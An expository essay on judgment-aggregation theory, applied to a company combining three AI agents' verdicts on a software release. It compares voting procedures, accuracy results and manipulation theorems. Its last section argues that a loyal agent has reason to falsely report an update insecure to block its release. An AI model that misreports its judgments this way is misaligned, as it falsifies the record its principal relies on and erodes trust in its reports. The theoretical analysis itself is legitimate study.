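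The groups can also agree on the facts and differ only in what they want. In a second version of the example, everyone knows that the bridge will both end the traditional way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group wants only the first effect and the other wants only the second, but each thinks the effect it wants is worth accepting the other.

Mongin argues that spurious unanimity does not oblige an outside observer to agree. Preferences alone don't justify a decision, so the observer has to look at the reasons behind them, and here the groups' reasons conflict. The observer may still support the bridge, but only by accepting one group's reasons over the other's, not because the groups agree on it.

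Mongin (2008) applied the same idea to judgment aggregation. He proved that only dictatorships remain possible even when independence is weakened to a version he considered defensible. He therefore blamed the impossibility on the requirement that the group follow its members whenever they are unanimous. On this view, the company need not hold the update back merely because A, B and C all would.

### Should a unanimous verdict bind the group?

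The strongest case for overriding a unanimous verdict arises when members have private evidence. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Suppose one in ten is white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer then asks each whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Someone who drew a white ball thinks the other person probably drew a black one, and so says "odd" with 90% confidence. Someone who drew a black ball says "even". If both say "odd", both must have drawn white balls, so the total is two and the unanimous answer is certainly wrong. Linear pooling would still give "odd" a probability of 90%. If they heard each other's answers, both would change their minds.

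Nehring's argument for overriding unanimity assumes that the members already know each other's judgments and still disagree, so it does not depend on private evidence. If the evidence on each condition has no bearing on the others, the judgments on the conditions contain everything relevant to the final decision. The members' verdicts on the decision add only information about who rejected which condition, which Nehring argues should not matter.

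Rearranging the votes in the three-check case supports this point. Suppose A rejects all three checks, while B and C accept all three. Each check still passes by two votes to one, but now two of the three agents recommend release. If the agents are equally reliable, the company knows as much about each check as before, so it would be strange to release the update in this case but not in the other.

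The rearrangement does not show that the company should release the update in either case, because that depends on how accurate the agents are. Suppose each check is equally likely to pass or fail before the agents look, the checks are unrelated, and each agent judges each check correctly with probability a, independently of all other judgments. On each check, the one "no" cancels one of the two "yes" votes, so the probability that the update passes that check is a. The probability that it passes all three is a³, whoever cast the "no" votes. This is 73% if a is 0.9, but only 34% if a is 0.7. If a is below about 0.79, the unanimous "no" is probably right, because the update probably fails at least one check and not because the agents agree.

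A different argument for following the premises is that a group should be able to explain its decisions. List contrasts two views. On what he calls the comprehensive deliberative account, a legitimate decision needs reasons that the group has also decided on, and its reasons and decisions should be consistent. A company that held the update back would have no reason to give its developers, since the group itself found that the update passed every check. On the minimal liberal account, the group should decide only what to do and leave the reasons private. Requiring members to agree on reasons can destroy their agreement on the decision. If the legislature declared that it was protecting the habitat out of respect for God's creation, atheists who had supported the decision might object.

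The minimal liberal account is more convincing for one-off decisions. As Pettit points out, even a group that never votes on reasons will eventually find that its past decisions conflict with its members' views on a new question.

The case against overriding unanimity is strongest when the members bear the consequences. In one of Nehring's examples, two people are considering an investment that returns ten times their money if two independent events both happen, and nothing otherwise. One thinks the events have probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the other thinks the reverse. Each puts the chance of success at 9%, just too low to justify investing. But if they average their probabilities, each event gets 50%, which makes the chance of success 25%. Nehring thinks they should not invest. Telling them to follow the 25% would mean overruling both of them about their own money, for their own good.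 They are entitled to make their own mistakes, and their disagreement alone does not prove that either is irrational.

Nehring's answer changes if the two are trustees investing a child's inheritance. Their preferences no longer count in their own right, and their judgments matter only as a guide to what is best for the child. A group judgment based on both trustees' views of each event can then override a unanimous "no". Nehring acknowledges that this is odd, because either trustee acting alone would be right to decline the investment that the two together should make.

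That conclusion depends on how the trustees combine their probabilities. Nehring notes that if they took the geometric mean for each event instead of the average, they would get 30% for each and 9% for both, and the conflict would disappear. Any argument for overriding the trustees therefore depends on the case for averaging.

The company's agents resemble the trustees in Nehring's distinction. They have no stake of their own in the release, and overruling all three does not overrule the company. The households' agents from the renovation example are closer to the investors. If all three oppose the work because none of the households wants it, a favourable vote on each consideration is a poor reason to go ahead.

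Even the company should not ignore a unanimous "no" if the agents might have a reason outside the checklist. For example, an agent may have seen similar updates fail but be unable to say which check this one fails. The company could ask each agent whether it would still oppose release if it accepted the majority's answer on every check. If all three would then support release, their verdicts add no information beyond their votes on the checks. If any would still oppose it, the checklist may be incomplete.

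## Procedures that restore consistency and what each gives up

In the original case with two conditions, A would release the update, B thinks it is unlawful and C thinks it is insecure, so majority voting produces the contradictory record "secure, lawful, hold back". Other procedures avoid the contradiction, but the impossibility theorems imply that each must fail some condition that majority voting meets. Some of these procedures release the update, some hold it back, and some return no verdict.

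### Voting on the conditions or on the release

Under the premise-based procedure, the agents vote on security and on lawfulness, and a program applies the release rule to the results. Both conditions pass by two votes to one, so the company releases the update. The record is complete and consistent, and every agent has the same say. The procedure violates independence because it ignores the agents' votes on release. A grading system also works this way if several models mark each criterion and a formula computes the overall grade.

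Under the conclusion-based procedure, the agents vote only on release, and the company holds the update back by two votes to one. Running a model several times and keeping the most common final answer works the same way. The conclusion-based procedure gives up completeness, since the company has no recorded view on security or lawfulness. If the agents vote to release, the company can still record both conditions as met, because every agent in the majority accepts both. If they vote to hold back, the company cannot infer the majority's view on either condition, and a team that wants to reuse part of the update cannot look up what was wrong with it.

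The French Constituent Assembly voted in this way in 1789, when it chose between one legislative chamber and two. In the political theorist Jon Elster's account, which List retells in *Collective Wisdom*, the Assembly had three groups of roughly equal size. The reactionaries expected a second chamber to stabilise the regime, which they did not want. The radicals wanted a stable regime but expected a second chamber to destabilise it. Only the moderates both wanted stability and thought a second chamber would bring it. The Assembly voted only on whether to have a second chamber, and rejected it. If members had instead voted sincerely on whether stability was desirable and whether a second chamber would bring it, both propositions would have passed.

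A company can also give each condition to a different specialist, which List calls the distributed premise-based procedure. This saves work and lets the best-informed agent decide each point. But the agents no longer count equally, and the outcome can depend on who gets which job. For example, the company holds the update back if A judges security and B judges lawfulness, but releases it if they swap. Three of the six ways to assign the two conditions to different agents lead to release.

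The premise-based procedure also requires someone to decide which questions are the premises, and the outcome can depend on that choice because conditions often have conditions of their own. Suppose an update is secure if the developers have either fixed a flaw or isolated the affected component, and lawful if the users consented or the data are anonymous. One agent accepts only the fix and the consent, another accepts only the isolation and the anonymity, and a third accepts none of the four. A majority rejects each of the four claims, so a vote on them holds the update back. But two of the three agents think the update is both secure and lawful, so a vote on those two questions releases it. Bovens and Rabinowicz describe this pattern in *Democracy and Argument* and call the premise-based procedure "unstable" because of it. A vote on the conclusion alone does not depend on which questions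 are chosen as premises.

### Which procedure is right more often

Bovens and Rabinowicz also compare how often the two procedures reach the correct verdict. Their example is a dean who grants tenure to candidates who are good at both teaching and research, but the model also fits the company. In their model, an odd number of agents judge two conditions. Each agent is right about each condition with probability r, and all errors are independent. Each condition holds with probability s, independently of the other. As before, M(x) is the probability that more than half the agents accept something that each accepts with probability x.

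One standard is to reach the right verdict for the right reasons, with no mistake about either condition. The premise-based procedure does this with probability M(r)². The conclusion-based procedure does so only if a majority of the agents are each right about both conditions, which has probability M(r²). The premise-based procedure always does better by this standard, because a majority that is right about both conditions guarantees a correct majority on each, but not the reverse. With r = 0.65, the premise-based procedure succeeds 52% of the time with three agents and 72% with eleven, compared with 38% and 30% for the conclusion-based procedure.

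The comparison changes if only the verdict matters. A group can correctly hold back an insecure update because it wrongly believes the update is unlawful. Counting such lucky cases, and writing M for M(r), the premise-based procedure is right with probability

s²M² + 2s(1 − s)[1 − M(1 − M)] + (1 − s)²[1 − (1 − M)²].

The three terms cover updates that meet both conditions, one condition and neither. For the conclusion-based procedure, the probability is

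s²M(r²) + 2s(1 − s)[1 − M(r(1 − r))] + (1 − s)²[1 − M((1 − r)²)].

The table gives some values, with a program that refuses every update for comparison.

| Agents | Accuracy on each condition (r) | Chance that each condition holds (s) | Premise-based | Conclusion-based | Always refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65% | 20% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| 3 | 65% | 50% | 76% | 77% | 75% |
| 3 | 65% | 80% | 62% | 56% | 36% |
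| 3 | 80% | 50% | 90% | 89% | 75% |
| 11 | 65% | 50% | 86% | 81% | 75% |

These figures fit Bovens and Rabinowicz's general finding that the premise-based procedure is usually more accurate than the conclusion-based one, but can be less accurate when the group is small, its members are not very accurate, and few candidates deserve a "yes".

The last column gives some reason to doubt that advantage. In the top row, 96% of updates fail at least one condition, so any procedure that refuses often will score well. The conclusion-based procedure refuses more often. It never releases an update that the premise-based procedure would hold back, because a majority can favour release only if majorities also accept both conditions. With three agents at 65%, it wrongly releases an update that fails one condition 13% of the time, compared with 20% for the premise-based procedure. But it also holds back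 62% of the updates that meet both conditions, compared with 48%. A company's choice between them should therefore depend on how much worse a bad release is than a needless delay, which Bovens and Rabinowicz leave open.

Being right for the right reasons matters more if other programs will rely on the entries for security and lawfulness, and this favours the premise-based procedure. That procedure also limits the damage from agents that stray from the company's criteria. An agent that reports only a view on release can ignore the law or add a private criterion without anyone noticing.

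### When earlier decisions bind later ones

Under sequential voting, the group takes the questions one at a time. It adopts the majority's answer unless its earlier answers already imply one, in which case it accepts the implied answer. The result is always consistent and complete, and nobody has to divide the agenda into premises and conclusions. List (2002), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, calls such processes "priority-to-the-past". A group of agents follows one if it keeps a shared memory and treats every entry as settled, or if each stage of a pipeline must accept the previous stage's output.

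Sequential voting violates independence, and its results can depend on the order of the questions. For A, B and C, the group follows the majority on whichever two questions come first and overrules the majority on the last.

| Last question | Resulting record | Same as the judgment set of |
|---|---|---|
| Release | secure, lawful, release | A |
| Lawfulness | secure, unlawful, hold back | B |
| Security | insecure, lawful, hold back | C |

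If the group starts with the question of release, for example, it decides to hold the update back. It then finds the update secure, so it must conclude that the update is unlawful, although two of the three agents think it is lawful. In a real system, the order might depend only on which report finished first.

*Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules* (Dietrich and List, 2007) gives an example in which the order of votes changes the outcome. Three members of a government consider whether a country has weapons of mass destruction, whether to take action against it, and whether to accept the rule that action is right if and only if the country has the weapons. One member accepts all three claims, another accepts only the call for action, and the third accepts only the rule. Majorities therefore deny that the country has the weapons, accept the rule and favour action. If the government votes on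 the weapons and then the rule, it must decide against action. If it votes on action and then the rule, it must conclude that the country has the weapons. The textbook *Judgment Aggregation* (Grossi and Pigozzi, 2014) uses the same case to illustrate this effect, which is called path dependence.

Path dependence can arise on exactly the agendas where majority voting can be inconsistent. Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2013) note in *Unanimity Overruled* that the order of the questions never affects the outcome if and only if every minimal inconsistent set on the agenda has two members. These are the simple agendas, on which majority voting is always consistent. On any other agenda, a consistent judgment set is a possible outcome exactly when no other consistent set agrees with the majority on all the same questions and at least one more, and the order determines which of these sets is chosen.

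The main result of Nehring and colleagues is that past votes can force a group to reject a proposition that all its members accept. Every agenda with a minimal inconsistent set of four or more propositions has some voting order and some profile of judgments for which this happens. It cannot happen if all the minimal inconsistent sets are smaller, because at most two earlier majority decisions are then needed to force the next answer. Any two majorities share a member, who accepts both decisions and therefore what follows from them, so the forced answer has at least one supporter.

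The three-check release rule has a conflict of four propositions: the update is secure, lawful and compatible, and the company should not release it. If the group votes on the checks first, it can end up releasing an update that every agent would hold back. Taking the vote on release first would prevent that, but it creates a different danger. Suppose A, B and C keep their original views on security and lawfulness, and all three agree that the update is compatible. They vote in this order:

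1. Release fails by two votes to one.
2. Security passes by two votes to one.
3. Lawfulness passes by two votes to one.
4. The group must now record the update as incompatible, since nothing else could justify holding it back.

All three agents think the update is compatible. Nehring and colleagues proved that no fixed order of questions avoids such results when a conclusion depends on three or more necessary conditions. Whichever question comes last, some combination of individual answers makes the group overrule a unanimous answer to it.

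For rankings, a suitable order of comparisons does exist. Suppose three agents rank four scanners w, x, y and z as wxyz, xyzw and yzwx, from best to worst. All three place y above z. But majorities prefer z to w, w to x and x to y, so a group that settles those three comparisons first must rank z above y. The group can avoid this by first comparing w with all the other scanners, then x with those that remain, and so on, which here gives yzwx. Nehring and colleagues proved that this method never overrules a unanimous comparison, however many options there are. A developer whose models compare answers in pairs could use this method without collecting more votes.

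### Choosing the closest consistent record

A distance-based rule applies to the whole agenda at once and selects the consistent judgment set closest to the agents' own sets. The most common measure is the Hamming distance, the number of questions on which two sets differ. A and B, for instance, disagree on lawfulness and on release, so their distance is 2. For the company's agenda, the rule selects from four consistent judgment sets.

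| Possible record | Distance from A | Distance from B | Distance from C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure, lawful, release | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Secure, unlawful, hold back | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Insecure, lawful, hold back | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Insecure, unlawful, hold back | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The contradictory majority record would have a total of 3, but the rule excludes it. Rejecting everything is the worst of the consistent options, and the agents' own sets tie for the best. Adopting one of these sets would mean releasing the update, and adopting either of the other two would mean holding it back, so the rule does not settle even the main question. The company could break ties at random or in favour of caution. If it always sides with the same agent, it no longer treats the agents equally.

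Computer scientists developed this approach for merging databases. It violates independence, because the verdict on each question depends on the answers to all the others. In return, it follows the majority whenever the majority is consistent, and otherwise departs from it as little as possible.

The rule gives a clearer answer in the three-check case, where each agent rejects a different check and all oppose release. Each agent's set differs from each of the other two on two checks, for a total of 4. Accepting every check and releasing the update would differ from each agent's set on one check and on release, for a total of 6. The agents' sets tie again, but all three reject release. The company therefore holds the update back however it breaks the tie, and its choice affects only which check the record shows as failed.

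The same holds for any checklist on which every item is necessary. If all n agents oppose release, releasing the update adds n points of disagreement on that question alone. Rejecting the least-supported item instead adds fewer than n points, because at least one agent rejects that item too. The distance-based rule therefore never releases an update that every agent would hold back.

That protection depends on a questionable feature of the Hamming distance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Duddy and Piggins object that it counts some disagreements twice. A and B disagree about release only because they disagree about lawfulness, so the distance between their sets should arguably be 1. Duddy and Piggins propose counting the smallest number of logically coherent changes that turn one set into the other. A's set is then one change from B's and one from C's, while B's and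 C's are two changes apart. A's set wins with the smallest total distance, 2, and the company releases the update. On a checklist, this measure amounts to counting only disagreements about the items, so the rule gives the same results as the premise-based procedure. In the three-check case, the company would release the update against the wishes of all three agents.

Another variant gives the opposite answer for A, B and C. Grossi and Pigozzi describe a method by Miller and Osherson that looks for the smallest change to the agents' votes that would make the majority consistent. Changing one answer is enough to hold the update back. If B had also thought the update insecure, majorities would have found it lawful but insecure. If C had also thought it unlawful, majorities would have found it secure but unlawful. Releasing it would take two changes, because B or C would have to change its answers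 on both the condition it rejected and release. The instruction to choose the closest consistent answer is therefore incomplete, since the Hamming distance produces a tie, the corrected distance leads to release, and Miller and Osherson's method leads to holding the update back.

A company that worries about its most dissatisfied agent could minimise the largest distance between the record and any one agent's judgments, instead of the total distance. That makes ties more common. In the three-check case, five records tie for best, and the company would release the update under one of them.

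Distance-based rules can also require a lot of computation. If the agents can answer k questions freely and the rest follow, there are 2ᵏ consistent judgment sets, which is 1,024 for ten questions and more than a billion for thirty. With a simple checklist, the program doesn't have to search them all. When the majorities conflict, it need only compare releasing the update with rejecting the least-supported item. Agendas with more complex connections between questions are harder, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the general problem has high computational complexity. It also describes Grandi's average-voter rule, which requires less computation because it picks from only the sets that the agents submitted, choosing the one closest to the rest. A program that generates many answers and keeps the one most similar to the others works on the same principle.

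### Requiring more than a majority

A group can require more support before it accepts any proposition, instead of overruling a majority on some question. Suppose a group of n agents accepts proposition φ when at least m(φ) of them do. Dietrich and List showed that the group's judgments are always consistent if and only if, for every minimal inconsistent set of k propositions on the agenda, the thresholds of those propositions add up to more than n(k − 1).

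On the company's agenda, the largest such set is {secure, lawful, hold back}, so k is 3. If every proposition has the same threshold m, the condition is 3m > 2n, so each proposition needs votes from more than two thirds of the agents. A group of nine needs seven votes, and a group of three needs all three. This threshold works because if all three propositions passed, at least one agent would have to accept all of them, which no consistent agent does. The limits are the same as for pooled probabilities, so a ten-item checklist requires more than ten elevenths of the votes, or at least 92 out of 101.

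For A, B and C, no proposition has three supporters, so the group accepts nothing. The supermajority rule treats all agents and all propositions alike and keeps independence, but it gives up completeness. For example, if nine agents judge an update that meets both conditions, and each has an independent 80% chance of being right about each condition, seven or more agree on whether to release it only about a third of the time.

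As with pooled probabilities, the group can also accept both conditions without reaching a verdict on release. Dietrich and List's conditions imply that, with a single threshold, only requiring unanimity prevents this on the company's agenda.

High thresholds suit a system that can pass undecided cases to a person. If nobody handles those cases, leaving a question open favors the status quo, because the update stays unreleased until someone acts. List cites the UN Security Council as a body that often fails to reach a decision because its standard of agreement is so demanding.

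The veto rule avoids open questions by setting different thresholds for "yes" and "no". The group accepts "secure", "lawful" or "release" only if every agent does, but it accepts "insecure", "unlawful" or "hold back" if even one agent does. In the conflict between "secure", "lawful" and "hold back", the thresholds add up to n + n + 1, which is more than 2n, so the record is consistent. It is also complete, since either all agents accept a proposition or at least one rejects it. Many safety filters work like this, with several checks that can each block an output.

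The veto rule gives up neutrality by making "no" easier to reach than "yes". Its record for A, B and C, "insecure, unlawful, hold back", ranked last by Hamming distance, and the rule holds back many good updates. It also fails once the company asks whether to keep the update for further work, because "insecure", "unlawful" and "keep" then form a new conflict. Their thresholds add up to only n + 2, which is not more than 2n for any group of two or more.

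### Letting one agent decide

A company can avoid combining judgments by letting one agent decide. It then releases the update if A leads, but not if B or C does. The record is consistent as long as the lead agent is, and the procedure keeps independence and neutrality but gives up anonymity. This was the most common arrangement in Zhao and colleagues' survey of language-model systems.

Relying on a lead agent gives up the information that the other agents hold. Under the assumptions of Bovens and Rabinowicz, a majority vote on each condition by three agents with 65% accuracy gets both conditions right 52% of the time. A lead agent does as well only if it is right about each condition 72% of the time. If the three agents usually make the same mistakes, relying on one loses less information, because their majority is barely more accurate than a single agent.

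A lead agent that reads the others' reports before deciding can use some of their information, but the developer then does not know what rule it follows. The company can at least run a short program that rejects any output record that breaks the release rule.

### Reducing disagreement instead of changing the rule

All these procedures accept the agents' disagreement as it is. Another approach is to keep majority voting and try to prevent the profiles on which it fails, which gives up universal domain. In *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, List (2002) identified a pattern of disagreement on which majority voting never fails and called it *unidimensional alignment*. Here "alignment" refers to an ordering of the group's members, not to whether an agent's judgments are those its principal would endorse, so both faithful and unfaithful agents can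 satisfy the condition.

A profile is unidimensionally aligned if the members can stand in a line such that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all to the left or all to the right of those who reject it. Three agents that differ only in strictness fit this pattern. In any odd-sized group, the majority judgments are those of the middle member. In an even-sized group, the majority accepts whatever the middle two both accept, and only tied questions stay open. List also proved that on these profiles majority voting is the only rule that treats all members alike, satisfies systematicity, and gives consistent and deductively closed judgments that are complete except for ties. A different agent may be in the middle in the next case, so the middle member is not a dictator.

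A, B and C cannot form such a line because all three would have to stand at an end, and a line has only two. C must stand at an end because only C rejects "secure", B because only B rejects "lawful", and A because only A accepts "release".

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If two more agents shared A's views, the five still could not form a suitable line, but majorities would accept both conditions and release. Grossi and Pigozzi describe Dietrich and List's value-restriction, a weaker condition that still guarantees consistency. It requires every minimal inconsistent set to contain two propositions that no agent accepts together. A, B and C fail this test too, because A accepts "secure" and "lawful", B accepts "secure" and "hold back", and C accepts "lawful" and "hold back".

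According to List, members who disagree on the answers can still be unidimensionally aligned if they agree on a single dimension, such as liberal to conservative, and each proposition has a cut-off point on that dimension that separates acceptance from rejection. Agents that read the same file and differ only in how much risk they tolerate might meet this condition. Agents that divided up the reading have the most reason to disagree while serving one principal, but they are less likely to meet the condition because each may know of a different problem.

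Discussion might bring the agents closer to such a pattern. Suppose B comes to share C's doubts about security. B now rejects both conditions, the agents can be ordered A, C, B, and the majority adopts C's view that the update is lawful but insecure. If C instead comes to accept B's view that the update is secure, A and C both favour release, and the majority releases the update. The majority is consistent in both cases, so the company cannot tell from consistency alone whether the right agent changed its mind.

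The evidence that discussion has this effect is limited. List reports some empirical support from his work with colleagues on human groups, but adds that disagreement can remain deep even on an expert panel with no conflicts of interest. Grossi and Pigozzi treat it as an open question when debate before a vote will produce unidimensional alignment. They also cite work by Regenwetter and colleagues, who found that voters' actual preferences systematically violate the comparable conditions for rankings. In a mass electorate, almost every permitted ranking will have some supporters. A small group of agents may fit such conditions better, but a developer would have to measure this.

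Each round of discussion also takes time and computation, and agents that adopt each other's answers without examining the evidence lose the independence that made their majority more accurate than one agent. The philosopher Jon Williamson therefore recommends a procedure, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which a group first merges its members' evidence, then works out how strongly that evidence supports each claim, and finally uses decision theory to choose its judgments. Agents that cannot share all their evidence still need a rule for aggregating their judgments.

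### The procedures compared

The table shows which conditions from the impossibility theorems each procedure satisfies and which it violates on the company's three-question agenda. Collective rationality means both consistency and completeness.

| Procedure | Result for A, B and C | Keeps | Loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on every question | Secure, lawful, hold back | Universal domain, completeness, anonymity, independence, neutrality | Consistency |
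| Premise-based | Secure, lawful, release | Universal domain, collective rationality, anonymity | Independence |
| Conclusion-based | Hold back, with no view on the conditions | Universal domain, consistency, anonymity, independence | Completeness, neutrality |
| Sequential voting | A's, B's or C's set, depending on the order | Universal domain, collective rationality, anonymity | Independence |
| Distance-based (Hamming) | Tie between A's, B's and C's sets | Universal domain, collective rationality, anonymity if the tie-break is impartial | Independence |
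| Supermajority above two thirds | No verdict on anything | Universal domain, consistency, anonymity, independence, neutrality | Completeness |
| Veto rule | Insecure, unlawful, hold back | Universal domain, collective rationality, anonymity, independence | Neutrality |
| One fixed lead agent | The lead agent's own set | Universal domain, collective rationality, independence, neutrality | Anonymity |
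| Majority vote among unidimensionally aligned agents | Not applicable unless an agent changes its mind | Collective rationality (apart from ties), anonymity, independence, neutrality | Universal domain |

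## Why faithful agents may misreport their judgments

The procedures compared so far assume that agents report their judgments sincerely, but an agent loyal to its principal can still have a reason to report something it does not believe.

Suppose the company uses the premise-based procedure, and B expects the others to vote as they did before. B thinks the update is secure but unlawful, so B wants the company to hold it back. If B reports honestly, both conditions pass and the update goes out. But B can block the update by falsely reporting that it is insecure.

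| | Secure? | Lawful? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | yes | yes | |
| Agent B (false report on security) | no | no | |
| Agent C | no | yes | |
| Group | no | yes | no (derived) |

B gets the decision it wanted, but the record now lists the update as insecure and lawful, when B believes it is secure and unlawful. C could have blocked the release in the same way, by denying that the update is lawful.

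### Opportunities and incentives

*Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List 2007) separates the opportunity to change a group's verdict by misreporting from the incentive to do so. A rule is *manipulable* if, for some profile, the group's verdict on some proposition differs from an agent's own judgment, and the agent could make the two match by submitting a false judgment set. Manipulability depends only on the rule. A rule is *strategy-proof* if no agent ever gets an outcome it prefers by misreporting, which also depends on what the agents want.

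Their main theorem is that, under universal domain, a rule is non-manipulable if and only if it satisfies independence and monotonicity. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) explains why these two conditions are sufficient. Independence lets a would-be manipulator consider one proposition at a time, and monotonicity means that supporting a proposition can only help it, so an agent does best by supporting exactly what it believes.

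For the other direction, suppose a rule violates independence. Then there are two profiles in which the same agents accept some proposition φ, but the group accepts φ in only one of them. We can change the first profile into the second by replacing one agent's judgment set at a time. At some step the group's verdict on φ flips, although the agent whose set changed has the same view of φ before and after, so the group agrees with that agent in one case and disagrees in the other. If the agent's true judgments are the ones that lead to disagreement, it can submit the other set and make the group agree with it on φ. B does this. It opposes release in both its true and its false report, but only the false one stops the release.

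Aggregation rules that violate monotonicity can also let agents get the outcome they want by misreporting. Under the parity rule, which accepts a proposition when an odd number of agents accept it, an agent can sometimes get a proposition accepted by denying it.

Of the procedures the company might use, premise-based, sequential and distance-based voting are manipulable under the theorem because they give up independence to gain consistency. Majority voting on every question, supermajority rules, the veto rule and a fixed lead agent are not manipulable. Conclusion-based voting is also not manipulable, since the agents vote only on release and a false vote can only push the result away from the one the agent favors.

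The veto rule is non-manipulable, consistent and complete on the company's three-question agenda without being a dictatorship. But Dietrich and List proved that on totally blocked agendas, any non-manipulable rule that always gives consistent and complete judgments, and can return either answer to every question, must be a dictatorship. The agenda becomes totally blocked once the company also asks whether to keep the update for further work. Dietrich and List's theorem is the counterpart for judgments of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, proved in the 1970s, that any non-dictatorial voting rule under which any of three or more candidates can win sometimes rewards an insincere ballot.

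Some rules limit manipulation. Botan and Endriss (2020), in *Majority-Strategyproofness in Judgment Aggregation*, require only that a rule resist manipulation when the majority judgments are consistent, either under sincere reporting or in the profile the manipulator is trying to reach. They prove that several rules meet this requirement, including the Kemeny rule, the distance-based rule with the Hamming distance. How much this would help the company depends on how it breaks ties and what its agents want. If the company breaks the tie between the three agents' sets in favour of A's, an agent B that cares only about release can still block the update by calling it insecure.

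### Caring about the verdict or the reasons

Strategy-proofness and non-manipulability coincide if every agent wants the group's judgments to match its own, even if it cares about some questions more than others. They can differ when agents care only about certain questions. Dietrich and List consider *reason-oriented* agents, who want the group to be right about the premises, and *outcome-oriented* agents, who care only about the conclusion.

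The premise-based procedure is strategy-proof for reason-oriented agents. B gains nothing by falsely calling the update insecure, since that makes the record worse on security and doesn't change it on lawfulness.

If the agents are instead outcome-oriented and B cares only about stopping the release, B should reject both conditions, because a "no" on either can never cause a release. C should do the same, and A should accept both. Each condition then gets one "yes" vote, just as release would in a direct vote. Dietrich and List proved that for outcome-oriented agents the premise-based and conclusion-based procedures lead to the same verdict in equilibrium, meaning when no agent can do better by changing its report. The company would hold the update back, as under conclusion-based voting, but it would also record the update as insecure and unlawful, even though two of the three agents think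 it is secure and two think it is lawful.

Most agents presumably care about both. Let g be the value to B of the right decision on release, and h the value of a correct entry on security. If B knows how A and C will vote, lying gains it g and loses it h, so B benefits only if g is greater than h. For an agent that weighs every question equally, g equals h, so it has no reason to lie.

B needs more to gain from lying when the votes are hidden. Suppose B thinks A and C are each equally likely to hold any of the four consistent judgment sets, independently of each other. B's lie changes the entry on security whenever A and C disagree on that question, which happens half the time. It stops a release only if they also both call the update lawful, which has a one in eight chance of happening along with the disagreement. The lie is therefore worth telling only if g is more than four times h. But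 if B puts no value on the entry, secrecy makes no difference, because B loses nothing by lying however the others vote.

### Pulling an average

Manipulation is even simpler with numerical estimates. Suppose three agents estimate how many days of testing an update needs, and the company uses the average.

| | Honest reports | Third agent exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Agent 2 | 12 | 12 |
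| Agent 3 | 20 | 38 |
| Average | 14 | 20 |
| Median | 12 | 12 |

The third agent reports 38, which moves the average to exactly the figure it believes. The first agent can retaliate by reporting 0, which lowers the average to 16.7. The company then learns little about testing from either number.

No agent gains by exaggerating when the group uses the median. Agent 3 is already above the median, so a higher report would leave the median at 12. A report below 12 would lower the median, but agent 3 wants it higher. Similarly, agent 1 wants a lower median, but a lower report would leave it at 12 and a report above 12 would raise it. Agent 2 has no reason to misreport because the median already matches its judgment.

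In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List extend the theory of manipulation to issues with many possible values. They call a rule manipulable if an agent who disagrees with the group's value on an issue can move that value toward its own by misreporting. Their Theorem 2 states that any non-manipulable rule satisfying universality must also satisfy issuewise independence and reinforcement monotonicity. These two conditions are necessary but not sufficient. The full list keeps independence and adds two requirements:

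- *Approach monotonicity*: if an agent's estimate moves closer to the group's, the group's estimate stays put.
- *Non-overshoot*: if an agent who agreed with the group changes its estimate, the group's estimate does not move further in that direction than the agent's did.

The median meets all of these conditions on every issue, but its results can be inconsistent when the issues are connected. More generally, Theorem 3 shows that no non-manipulable rule for a non-simple problem satisfies universality, collective rationality, anonymity and pairwise neutrality. This follows because such a rule would also satisfy issuewise independence and reinforcement monotonicity by Theorem 2, and Theorem 1 rules out that combination.

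Dietrich and List suggest taking the median on each premise and deriving the rest. The results are consistent, and no agent can move a premise closer to its own estimate by misreporting, but an agent can still manipulate the conclusion. In the GDP example, the premise medians give a GDP of 2,756 billion, but expert 1 believes it will be 2,900 billion. If expert 1 reports employment of 27.36 million instead of the 25 million it believes, its report becomes the median and the derived GDP rises to 2,900 billion. Expert 1 has to move the employment figure away from its own estimate to get the GDP figure it wants, much as B did with security.

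### When all the agents serve one principal

The theorems establish that opportunities to misreport exist, but we can only infer whether aligned agents would use them. The definition of alignment covers an agent's judgments, but not what the agent should report when it expects an honest report to lead to a bad decision. Dietrich and List say only that whether an agent misreports depends on what it knows about the others' judgments and whether it cares about truthfulness as well as the outcome.

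Suppose B wants only what is best for the company. Its belief that the update is unlawful doesn't settle whether it should lie, because the lie affects release only if A and C split on security and both find the update lawful. In that case, two colleagues with evidence of their own think B is wrong about the law, and B should take this into account.

As in the three-check case, suppose each condition is equally likely to hold or fail, and each agent independently judges it correctly with probability r. If A and C report honestly, B's lie matters only when each condition has two honest "yes" judgments and one "no", in which case both conditions hold with probability r². This is 64% at r = 0.8 and 42% at r = 0.65. If a bad release and a needless delay do equal harm, B serves the company best by telling the truth and allowing the release in the first case, and by lying in the second. If a bad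 release does three times as much harm as a needless delay, B should block any update with less than a 75% chance of meeting both conditions, so it has a reason to lie unless r is above about 0.87.

When a loyal B has reason to lie, the procedure is at fault because it releases updates that probably shouldn't go out given the agents' own findings. The company can remove that reason by changing the rule. At r = 0.65, if wrongly releasing an update is as bad as wrongly withholding one, the company makes the best use of three honest reports by releasing an update only if both conditions pass and at least one passes unanimously, so no agent that shares the company's aim could expect to improve the decision by lying.

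In *Judgment aggregation in search for the truth*, Bozbay, Dietrich and Peters (2014) study this kind of problem in general. Their voters all want true collective judgments and differ only in their private information, but can still have strategic reasons to misreport. The paper identifies which rules make efficient use of all the voters' information. In some cases, though not all, this can be done by setting a suitable quota of "yes" votes for each question.

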